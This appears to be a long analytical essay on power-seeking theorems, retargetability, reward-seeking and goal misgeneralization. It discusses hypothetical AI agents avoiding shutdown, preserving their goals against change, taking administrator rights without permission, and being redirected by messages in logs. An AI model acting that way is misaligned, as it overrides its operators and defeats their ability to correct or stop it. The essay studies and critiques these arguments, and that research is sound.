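The result about shutdown comes from comparing one state with all the alternatives together. If an agent could settle permanently in any of several states, average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any particular one of them. This is as true of each of the other states as it is of shutdown. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to idle there forever, though they may well pass through. An agent cannot leave shutdown, so a policy that ends up anywhere else must avoid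 shutdown entirely.

In Pac-Man, a player who dies immediately can reach only the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favor staying alive, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's scoring system.

The theorem also applies to the three-state server example. The rewards of 1, 0 and 3 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. In the long run, staying in the restricted state is best in two of these cases, and taking the administrator rights is best in the other four. In two of those four, the agent takes the rights to rebuild the service. In the other two, the administrator state itself has the reward of 3, so the agent takes the rights for their own sake. The theorem counts all four cases, whereas instrumental convergence concerns only power that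 is useful for something else. If the administrator state led to many more outcomes, the rights would be merely a means in a larger share of cases.

Optimal policies do not always head for the states with the most POWER. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner corrected readers of an earlier version of the work who thought they did. Suppose you can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career but lets you attend college afterwards. Trade school gives you more power, because all three careers remain open. But if each career is equally likely to be the one you value most, going straight to college is best two thirds of the time, because trade school would only delay the two careers that college leads to.

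Turner and colleagues include an environment with this structure in their paper. The state that leads to three outcomes has a POWER of 3/4 and the state that leads to two has a POWER of 2/3, yet going to the state with less POWER is twice as likely to be optimal.

### The agent in the theorem

The "agent" in these theorems is an optimal policy, which has the strongest kind of behavioral coherence. In every state, it makes the best possible choice according to a single reward function.

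An optimal policy also involves no mistakes about what an action will lead to. Assuming optimality therefore replaces the premises that the system can recognize when power would help with its goal and that it chooses actions because they help. It also covers the informal argument's premise that nothing outweighs the reason to seek power, because the reward function already includes everything the agent cares about. If someone would refuse to rob a bank out of respect for the law, then robbing banks is not optimal under their reward function.

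The theorems do not require a policy to perform any internal optimization, since a table of stored answers can be optimal without any search. They also do not require a training objective, since they would apply equally to an optimal policy written by hand. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to policies learned in training, which are rarely optimal, but they do not prove this.

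Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that such models treat AI agents as wise fools. The agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but the models describe them with simple reinforcement learning tools that capture little of how even humans think. This is a fair objection to treating the theorem as a description of a mind, but the theorem places no limits on what goes on inside an agent. It covers an agent with a sophisticated understanding of morality as long as the agent's choices are optimal for some reward function. The agent's moral understanding would affect which reward function that is.

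A system can be optimal for some reward function without seeking power. If the only reward is for being shut down, shutting down at once is optimal. If every state has the same reward, every policy is optimal. Turner and colleagues count reward functions rather than systems, so to predict what a system will do, we also need a claim about which reward functions it is likely to have.

### How the description of states affects the count

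The number of outcomes depends on what we treat as a separate state. If Pac-Man's death were ten different outcomes instead of one, the player would have twelve outcomes, only two of them fruits. If twelve different utilities were randomly shuffled among them, a fruit would be best one time in six.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner quotes an objection of this type. A student writes about everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog's contents in the state, different courses of action never lead to the same state, because the blog records the difference. The possible futures form a tree in which every state has the same number of branches. If the reward for each state is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state has equal POWER, and there is no tendency to seek power. But the blog makes no difference to what the student can do in the rest of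 the world.

Turner replies that we are not free to choose the description. Engineers training a policy decide what inputs it receives, such as camera images or game screens, and what outputs it can produce. These decisions and the environment's responses determine the states and actions. In Turner's view, the claim that Pac-Man's death by the red ghost is 5 googolplex different states is a factual claim about how the program encodes the game, and it is false. If it were true, Turner adds, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

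This is a good answer for systems that play video games. It is less helpful for an agent built on a language model, because the model's input is typically a transcript of the session so far, including the agent's own commands. By Turner's criterion, the agent's states would then contain an action log.

Suppose, for example, that the server agent can type the same commands whether or not it has administrator rights, and that commands it lacks permission for predictably return an error message. Each command leads to a different transcript. While the session continues, all states reachable after a given number of commands have equal POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. In this case, the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to use the administrator's password, though it still gives a reason to expect the agent to avoid having its session closed, because the transcript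 of a closed session stops growing.

Most of the reward functions in this count would be very strange. A reward for a transcript is in effect a reward for a whole history of actions, so most of them would give unrelated rewards to two sessions that differed by one mistyped command. If we consider only reward functions that depend on the condition of the server, the log makes no difference and the original tendencies return. Turner's reply specifies which states to use for a given system, but not whether the system is likely to have a goal that treats all those states as separate. The tendency to seek power depends on both.

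### From a count to a prediction

Thorstad presses this point with a modified version of the eight-state environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. The agent can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, so Proposition 6.9 implies that most reward functions favor entering it.

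Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They could accept that most AI agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could remove the threat by giving their agents this option. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. But then we can infer little about what agents will do from the number of states, and it no longer matters much that shutdown is only one state.

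Mathematically, most reward functions do favor Dreamland, and Turner accepts the same kind of consequence in the remark about the 5 googolplex states. But this doesn't give developers a remedy, because real goals are unlikely to assign unrelated values to different ways of counting sheep. An agent that cared about keeping a web service running would value every state in Dreamland equally. It would stay out because it could do nothing for the service from there, and it would avoid shutdown for the same reason. This is Bostrom's original, informal argument for avoiding shutdown, which doesn't involve counting states. The Dreamland case leaves that argument intact, but it shows that the count by itself is weak support for it.

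Thorstad also objects to reshuffling, which he calls "motivationally inert". An agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state above 2 will shut itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state in the right room, we get a different agent, which will go right. But the original agent still acts on its own values, which aren't changed by what a different agent would want.

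The count would be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad argues that this isn't generally true. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four actions. But the number of crimes available to him has little effect on how likely he was to become a criminal.

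Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that counting every member of an orbit equally is an assumption, that some members may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They suggest that the count is a reasonable guide when we have no information about the reward function, and that it may be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

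Using only simple reward functions does not by itself rule out power-seeking. Adding an instruction to swap certain states can turn a description of a harmless reward function into a description of a member of its orbit for which power-seeking is optimal, and the new description is often only slightly longer.

This still doesn't make the swap a likely mistake. A developer of the server agent might carelessly reward it for the number of programs it restarts. She is much less likely to accidentally swap the reward for a working service with the reward for a closed session. Thorstad similarly objects that the theorem ignores designers' choices. We want to know what will happen given the choices people actually make, and a result that ignores them shows at most that designers should use some judgment. A stronger conclusion would require showing that the mistakes designers or training processes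 actually make tend to favor power.

The theorems also cover only some environments. The environment must be finite, and the agent must observe its whole state, whereas in most real tasks it observes only part. Turner and colleagues add that irregular randomness can make it hard to find the exact copies the theorems require. If Pac-Man's ghosts moved at random, for instance, a player who stayed alive might have no way to guarantee any particular final screen. Certain death on a known screen would then have no exact copy among the player's other options, because chance would decide which screen each of those led to. The shutdown result also applies only to long-run average reward, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether it holds at discount rates slightly below 1.

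Finally, an agent with more POWER is better able to achieve its goals, but it does not necessarily have more power over other people. Thorstad points out that those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. Thorstad places avoiding shutdown at a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. It would help explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to take control, but not why the system would try.

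In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorems. Turner wrote that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The main objection was that the post gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. Turner added that the sequel with Tadepalli moved away from optimal policies and was more realistic about reward functions.

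## Replacing optimality with retargetability

The theorem of Turner and colleagues applies only to optimal policies, which few real systems follow. Turner and Tadepalli argue that its proof doesn't depend on optimality. If death has the highest utility for Pac-Man, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry the best outcome. The proof requires only that such a swap changes what the system does. They call this property retargetability, meaning that changing the goal input of a decision procedure changes the outcomes it produces.

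### The definition and the counting proof

Suppose a procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and produces an outcome, perhaps randomly. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and write p(A | θ) for the probability that the outcome is in A when the parameter is θ. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only death, while B contains the cherry and the apple.

The procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single reshuffling φ redirects every parameter that favors A:

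if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

Here φ·θ is the parameter after the reshuffling. In every orbit, a simply retargetable procedure favors B for at least as many members as it favors A. As in the theorem about optimal policies, the two numbers may be equal.

To get a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli define *n-fold* retargetability. It requires n reshufflings that meet three conditions:

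- Each reshuffling turns every parameter in the orbit that favors A into one that favors B.
- The results all belong to the set of parameters under consideration.
- Two different reshufflings never produce the same result, even if they start from different parameters.

Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favor B as favor A.

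To prove this, suppose k members of an orbit favor A. Each of the n reshufflings turns them into k different members that favor B, as the swap did in the proof about optimal policies. The last condition ensures that the results of different reshufflings don't overlap, so at least n × k members favor B. For a Pac-Man player who maximizes utility, death is best in two of the six cases, so k is 2. Swapping death with the cherry gives two cases in which survival is best, and swapping death with the apple gives two more, for a total of four.

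Without the last condition, the count can fail. Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure that favors death for three of the six orders of utilities and survival for the other three. Either swap turns any death order into a survival order, but the six resulting orders are just the three survival orders, each produced twice. The ratio of survival orders to death orders is therefore 1 to 1, even though there are two ways to redirect every death order.

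The theorem also gives a minimum size for the majority for optimal policies, which Turner and colleagues had left open. In their eight-state environment, avoiding shutdown maximizes long-run average reward for at least three quarters of the reward functions in every orbit, because the agent could stay permanently in any of three states other than shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

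### Procedures that pass and procedures that fail

Turner and Tadepalli test their definition on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and treasure. The player has five actions at the start: up, down, left, right and jump. Let A contain only "down" and B contain the other four.

A maximizer picks the action with the highest reward. If that action is "down", swapping its reward with any other action's makes that other action best. There are four such swaps, so the maximizer is 4-fold retargetable.

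A uniform random chooser picks something in B with probability 4/5 and "down" with probability 1/5, whatever the rewards. No reward function makes it favor "down", so there is nothing to redirect, and it meets the definition trivially. A chooser that always picks "down" fails the definition because no swap changes its choice.

The last procedure learns by trial and error. It acts 100 times, usually repeating whichever action has looked best so far but exploring others with probability ε, and then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. Each action's reward is fixed, so the learner will settle on the best action if it has tried it at least once. The probability that it never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 0.6% if ε is 0.2. The learner may not end up with an optimal policy, but it is still 4-fold retargetable.

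Procedures that choose among outcomes can also be far from optimal. A *satisficer*, for example, picks at random from all outcomes whose utility reaches some threshold. The table shows how five procedures behave in the Pac-Man example across the six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0.

| Procedure | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
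| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always dies | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that survival is strictly ahead in two thirds of cases for the satisficer too, but their figures give one third. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because death is never ahead.

Averaged over the six cases, the probability of survival is 2/3 for every procedure in the table except the one that always dies. The other procedures can distinguish death from a fruit only by its utility, if at all. Each outcome has each utility equally often across the cases, so each is chosen a third of the time, and the agent survives in two of the three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that the tendency holds for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its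 options, as long as B contains n copies of A and swapping those copies leaves the full set of options unchanged.

Having more options is not enough without the copies. Suppose that a surviving Pac-Man must choose between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with these chances reversed. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximizer prefers death whenever its utility is 10 or 9, because neither gamble is then worth more than 7. Death is therefore best in four of the six cases, even though survival offers two options and death only one.

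The definition also covers things that nobody would call agents. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a procedure that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 as input. Pac-Man dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. The procedure is retargetable because changing a 1 to any other number leads to survival, even though the number is not a goal. Neither this procedure nor the random chooser does any search or has a training objective, and the random chooser's choices do not fit any ranking of outcomes. The counting result therefore requires none of the three senses of agency.

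### Choosing a destination and getting there

A retargetable system's tendencies depend on whether changing its input redirects its actions or its outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first action is "down". If changing the rewards redirects only the choice of action, the player will usually pick one of the other four actions and die. If it redirects the choice of final outcome, the player will usually pick "down", because most outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli think systems that are retargetable only over actions are less worrying, but also less useful.

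A random chooser that chooses among outcomes randomly picks one of the screens a player could be seeing after 1,000 steps, then picks a policy that leads there. Far more of these screens are outside the first room than inside it, so the player usually leaves. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that this differs from acting at random at each step, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination differs from turning the steering wheel at random. A player who pressed random buttons would be unlikely to get far in a temple full of traps. Choosing among outcomes therefore assumes the competence to reach whichever screen is picked.

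Even with this assumption, an agent that tends to end up in the larger set of outcomes may not steer toward that set when something gets in the way. Suppose the server agent could leave the server in any of twelve final conditions, nine of which require administrator rights. If it picks one at random and competently brings it about, it will take the rights three quarters of the time. But if an operator deletes the password file before the agent chooses, only the three conditions that don't require the rights remain possible, and the agent picks one of those. It has no reason to protect the file beforehand or restore it afterwards.

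An agent that maximized a utility function over the twelve conditions might behave very differently. If its favorite condition required the password, and it could foresee and prevent the deletion, it would. Both agents are retargetable, but the argument for AI risk is about systems that people would try to stop, so it requires systems that respond to obstacles. Retargetability alone does not ensure that they do.

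Thorstad groups this theorem with others that establish a tendency to keep options open or avoid shutdown, which he distinguishes from a tendency to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli connect the two by saying that states with high POWER generally allow larger sets of outcomes. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the theorem concerns only which set the outcome falls in. The random chooser takes the administrator rights because most outcomes can be reached only with them, and it would do the same if it had no use for power.

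### Learning to leave the first room

A maximizer and a random chooser over outcomes both start with policies that work, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm has to discover them. To study this case, Turner and Tadepalli use a reward function that gives reward at the end of the game for the items the player is carrying. It has only four parameters: the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet. Such a function is closer to what people write in practice than one that assigns an unrelated number to every possible screen.

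The first room contains a key but none of the other items. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a perfect maximizer of this reward favors leaving the room at least three times as often as staying, because the key's value can be swapped with any of the other three values.

They argue that the same is not true of DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games. In published tests, DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, so they infer that it never picked up the first key. It therefore never received any reward, and its training would have gone the same way even if the sword had been worth a thousand points. Since no set of values would have led DQN to leave the room, swapping the values cannot redirect it.

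Turner and Tadepalli then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find the sword. They assume that every item has a different positive value. If the trained player stays in the first room, they argue, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two values would make the player leave to get the sword. This argument has a small flaw, because they also say that the player could finish with both items, which is always worth more than the key alone. A fully competent player would therefore leave whatever the values were, so the algorithm would still be retargetable, but trivially.

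Go-Explore, the algorithm that solved the game in 2021, remembers promising places and returns to them before exploring further. Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably retargetable across the whole level. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, since a good training method should work for many tasks. In 2022, they attributed the lack of danger from trained agents to limited retargetability. They thought the agents were unable to learn the complex behavior needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, not that the agents had harmless goals.

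This inference is convincing for exploration, because an algorithm that never reaches an outcome cannot learn to produce it, but it is less convincing for skill in general. A program can go from beginner to champion at Go without becoming able to affect anything outside the board. A system trained to imitate recorded human play might become very good at Montezuma's Revenge even though its training involved no reward function to swap. The comparison between DQN and Go-Explore is also based on how well each explores a single game. A direct test would train each algorithm many times with the item values swapped and record how often the player left the room.

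### The training process and the trained policy

The DQN and Go-Explore examples concern the retargetability of the training process. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly attribute retargetability to this process and power-seeking to the policy it produces. The process takes in a reward function and outputs a policy. If developers change the reward function and train again, they may get a different policy, but the old one still behaves as it did before.

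The trained policy might be a table of stored moves with no goal input and still be one of the many possible policies that leave the first room. Kenton and colleagues likewise locate agency mainly in the training process.

Suppose the server agent's developers could have rewarded any one of the twelve final conditions, and their training method is good enough to produce an agent that brings about whichever condition they reward. Nine of the twelve reward functions would then produce an agent that takes the administrator rights. This conclusion requires that changing the reward changes what the agent learns to do, but it doesn't require the agent to plan or to have coherent preferences across situations. Having a training objective is not enough, because DQN had one and changing the item values would have made no difference to what it learned.

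Thorstad's objection that such theorems ignore designers' choices still applies, because the result counts reward functions. The condition that reshuffled parameters must belong to the set under consideration partly answers this objection. We can count only the reward functions that developers might plausibly use, provided their reshuffled versions are plausible too. The item values in Montezuma's Revenge meet this condition, since a designer might easily value swords above keys or the reverse. A reward for keeping the service running doesn't meet it if the reshuffled version rewards closing the agent's session.

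Turner and Tadepalli speculate that capable agents may optimize internally represented goals, and that different reward functions would produce different goals. Their theorem does not depend on either claim. It also does not cover how a trained agent would behave in situations unlike its training, unless those situations are part of the outcomes being compared.

### Retargeting by prompt

A company usually gives a language model a new job by changing its prompt rather than retraining it, so we might treat the deployed agent as the decision procedure and the prompt as its parameter. Turner and Tadepalli analyze planning and reinforcement learning rather than prompts, so the argument below is an inference from their definition, not a published theorem.

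Suppose the company could ask the server agent for any one of the twelve final conditions, and the agent brings about whichever one the prompt names. The agent can reach three of the conditions with its restricted rights, but it needs the administrator's password for the other nine. Those nine divide into three groups of three, and we can swap each group with the three that don't need the password. The agent is therefore 3-fold retargetable, and it uses the password for three times as many prompts as it doesn't.

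This does little to help the company predict what the agent will do. The company has written only one prompt, "keep the service running", and the agent can do this with restricted rights. In the nine prompts that lead it to use the password, someone has asked for a result that requires it. The argument from instrumental convergence leads to a more troubling prediction, that the agent will take the password even when nobody has asked for anything that requires it.

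Retargetability might matter here if the prompt leaves the final condition open. If the company tells the agent to minimize downtime over the next year, the agent could set up the server in many ways, and the best may require wider rights. But whether the agent looks for the best setup depends on how it interprets and pursues the instruction. An agent that restarts programs whenever they fail could respond well to new prompts without considering other setups.

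How far a prompt will redirect an agent also depends on how fully the agent uses its abilities. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It estimates a model's capabilities from subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on a larger task. A server agent might be able to read logs, compare repairs and change settings, yet fail to combine these steps when the prompt calls for it. It would then be less retargetable than its abilities suggest. DQN's problem was different, because it could not reach the other rooms at all.

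A new instruction may also redirect an agent only partly. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents managing a simulated investment portfolio received one goal and then a competing one, such as low emissions and high profits. When asked at the end what goal they were generally following, some agents stated a mixture of the two or the competing goal, instead of the one in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task). These answers generally matched the study's separate scores for goal drift. The relevant parameter may therefore be the whole record of a session, not just its opening instructions. If so, a message in a log file or support ticket might redirect the server agent without anyone at the company changing its prompt.

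Developers can deliberately make an agent less retargetable in some respects. If they train the server agent to refuse any task that requires a password nobody gave it, the nine prompts no longer lead it to gain administrator rights. Prompts can still change which of the three permitted tasks it does.

An agent could also ignore a change of prompt for a more worrying reason, which is that training gave it a final goal it pursues regardless of the prompt. By Bostrom's argument, it would have a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal. It would be as hard to redirect by prompt as an agent with a trained refusal, even though the process that trained it might have been highly retargetable. Low retargetability in a deployed agent is therefore not always reassuring. If prompts can easily redirect an agent, that is some evidence that it has no fixed goal that overrides instructions.

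The company could learn more by running all twelve prompts on a test copy of the server with the password file in place. If the agent used the password for exactly the nine tasks that required it, it would be acting as we expect a competent system that follows instructions to act. If it also used the password for the other three tasks, retargetability would not explain why.

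## From a training objective to a learned goal

Suppose the server agent's developers rewarded it for repairing simulated faults. They know what they rewarded, but to predict what the agent will do with an administrator's password, they also need to know what, if anything, it learned to pursue. A natural guess is that it learned to pursue the reward.

### What reward does during training

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner 2022) argues that this guess is usually wrong. Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot like this would press its own reward button instead of picking up trash. The definition concerns behavior, so a robot could meet it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

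The essay's argument concerns policy-gradient methods, a kind of reinforcement learning in which rewards directly adjust the network's weights. Suppose a person presses the reward button each time the robot puts trash in a can. The robot was probably processing information about trash at the time, so the adjustments strengthen its tendency to recognize trash, approach it and grab it. The robot may later find out that the button causes these adjustments. But it made none of its earlier decisions in order to get the button pressed, so training has not strengthened a tendency to decide that way.

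The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone. If it has learned the goal of putting trash away and understands how training works, it can predict that pressing the button would make it care about the button and neglect the trash. Bostrom gave the same reason for agents to preserve their final goals. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope adds that such a system would probably want control over the button, so that nobody could change its values in ways it would reject. So an agent that does not value reward can still have a reason to seek power.

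One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who aim mainly at genetic fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching red objects in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes with red doors. An agent that seeks one of these things will do just as well in training as one that seeks reward.

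Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will eventually find an optimal policy, but Turner argues that their conditions do not hold in the real world. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

These arguments show that we cannot infer that a system seeks reward just because developers trained it with one. They do not show that reward-seeking is rare, and it may be more likely in systems trained on many different tasks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025, points out that a collection of task-specific habits works poorly in an unfamiliar training environment. If the system knows which actions would score well there, training will strengthen motivations that work in every environment, and seeking reward is one of them. *Physics of RL*, from March 2026, finds in a toy mathematical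 model that reward-seeking reasoning can dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough, even if it is very improbable at the start.

A network can also learn to follow reward if its input includes past rewards. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between two levers, only one of which gives reward, and the rewarded lever changes without warning. The policy that scores best in training switches levers after a few failures. A network that has learned this policy will keep switching to the rewarded lever even after training ends and its weights stop changing. A policy-gradient method could produce this network, although the method only adjusts weights.

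Language models complicate this further because they have usually read a great deal about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike the cleaning robot, a language model might already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that the essay had not analyzed this case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, reports that signs of "reward-seeking-like motivations" are starting to appear, and argues that several similar motivations are about as plausible.

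Whether a system learns to seek reward thus depends on its inputs, its earlier training and the variety of its tasks. The fact that it had a training objective is not enough to show that it seeks reward.

### When the coin moves

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed experimentally that an agent can learn a goal other than its training objective. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

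Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to optimize a different reward from the one used in training. The error was not in the reward function, which rewarded the coin correctly throughout.

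An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

It is harder to say what the agent did learn to pursue. The training method produces an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and that the presence of the coin, which the developers had rewarded, made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 cases. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh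 and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent does not weigh the coin against the end of the level and choose the latter.

In "goal misgeneralization," an observer therefore infers the goal from behavior. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by comparing two explanations of a policy's path, that the policy is aiming at some reward or that it is following an arbitrary fixed rule. In a small grid world, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. They state that goal misgeneralization can occur without any learned search process and that their work does not demonstrate one.

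Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to power. They rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but testing reversed the ratio. In testing, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys had been an instrumental goal in training, and the agent kept pursuing it beyond the point where it was useful.

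A server agent might acquire a habit of collecting passwords in the same way. The training objective would then have produced a form of power-seeking that requires no planning. But the habit would form only if passwords had been useful in training, and it would not give the agent a reason to seek other kinds of power.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The reward function was the same in every version, so a training objective does not determine a learned goal, even when the learning algorithm and the game are also the same.

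### Counting the goals that fit

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether we can predict power-seeking without knowing which goal an agent learned. They take the reward function as given and compare the goals an agent might have learned from it, whereas the retargetability theorem compares reward functions that developers might have used.

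They divide the environment into states the agent visited during training and states it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each training state is the best. For a CoinRun agent, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

In their *shutdown setting*, the agent is in a new state. One action is certain to lead to a shutdown state, where the agent collects a reward once and the process ends. The other actions lead to other new states. Some of these are *recurrent*, meaning that some policy is certain to keep returning to them. The simplest recurrent state is one where the agent can stay forever.

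Suppose the company moves the server agent to a new data center. The agent can shut itself down, or it can take over any one of nine services and run it indefinitely. Running each service is a recurrent state, so there are nine. To compare them with shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar use an expected discounted visit count:

V = expected sum of γ^(t − 1) over all steps t at which the agent is in the state

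If the agent first runs a service at step five and keeps running it, the visit count at γ = 0.9 is 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.6561/0.1, or about 6.6. Shutdown happens at step one and counts once, so its visit count is 1.

Suppose the learned goal gives shutdown a reward of 10, one of the services a reward of 1, and everything else 0. Shutting down is worth 10 and running that service is worth about 6.6, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down is worth 1 and running the service is worth about 66, so the agent runs the service.

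The same swap works for every goal that favors shutdown. Shutdown can beat a service only if the shutdown reward is at least V times the service's reward. Since V is greater than 1 and no reward is negative, shutdown must have the larger reward. After the swap, the service has the larger reward and the agent collects it many times, so shutting down is no longer best.

Both states are new, so the swap does not change the rewards the agent received in training. Krakovna and Kramar infer that the swapped goal is also in the training-compatible set. There are nine possible swaps, one for each service, and each moves shutdown's high reward to that service. Every goal that favors shutdown therefore has nine separate counterparts that favor avoiding it.

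If n recurrent states have visit counts above 1, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favor avoiding shutdown. For the nine services, that is at least 90%. This excludes goals that make the agent indifferent, such as one that gives every new state a reward of zero.

A higher discount rate can increase n. A service that took 30 steps to reach would have a visit count of 0.47 at γ = 0.9, so it would not be included, but at γ = 0.99 its count would be about 75.

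### What the theorem takes for granted

Krakovna and Kramar's first main assumption is that the agent learns a goal, and they call for research on how likely this and their other main assumptions are to hold. They define a goal as a set of internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes, which they treat as equivalent to a reward function. But their proof never uses the representations. It requires only that the agent's choices are optimal for the same reward function in training and in the new state. A table of stored moves could meet this condition, so the theorem assumes a demanding form of behavioral coherence but not internal optimization.

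A system can perform well in training without this coherence. *The behavioral selection model* describes "kludges", collections of motivations that each operate only in certain contexts but together earn the highest possible reward in training. One motivation might apply when automated tests grade the system's code, and another when a second model grades its writing. We could describe this system's behavior in training as the pursuit of a single goal, but its behavior in a new data center might not fit that description.

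The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally on its goal in the new state. The goal set is defined by behavior in training states, so an agent can have a goal in the set and still pursue it badly elsewhere. The 2023 CoinRun agent sometimes jumped against the right wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. The argument probably doesn't need full optimality, since the retargetability theorem also covers less capable procedures. But the agent's choice in the new state must still depend on its learned goal, so that the swap would change that choice.

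Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the CoinRun results. Levels with a moved coin are new states, and the compatible set includes reward functions that favor almost any behavior in them. If training picked goals this way, behavior in these levels would vary widely between runs. But Langosco and colleagues found consistent behavior across runs with different random seeds. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Both choices fit the training equally well, but the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.

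The theorem still holds without a uniform draw if each goal favoring shutdown is no more likely than any of its nine swapped counterparts. Whether this is true depends on what else shapes learned goals. *The behavioral selection model* lists considerations on both sides. There are many possible long-term goals, and almost any of them would give a system a reason to seek power. But context-specific habits are faster to compute, and developers can make the motivations they intend especially prominent in training.

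For example, the server agent's developers might shut it down in thousands of simulations and reward it for cooperating. If we count all shutdowns as one state, the theorem does not apply, because it requires the shutdown state to be new. If we count shutdown in the new data center as a separate state, the theorem applies and gives 90%, the same figure as without this training. But an agent that learned "move right" from thousands of levels might also learn "cooperate with shutdown" from thousands of simulations, and the 90% figure does not account for this kind of generalization.

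The assumption that rewards are nonnegative also matters. Suppose shutdown has a reward of −1 and running a service has a reward of −0.5. The total reward is −1 for shutting down and about −3.3 for running the service, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, the totals are −0.5 for shutting down and about −6.6 for running the service, so it still shuts down. We cannot fix this by adding a constant to every reward to make them all positive, because an agent that keeps running would collect the constant more often than one that shuts down.

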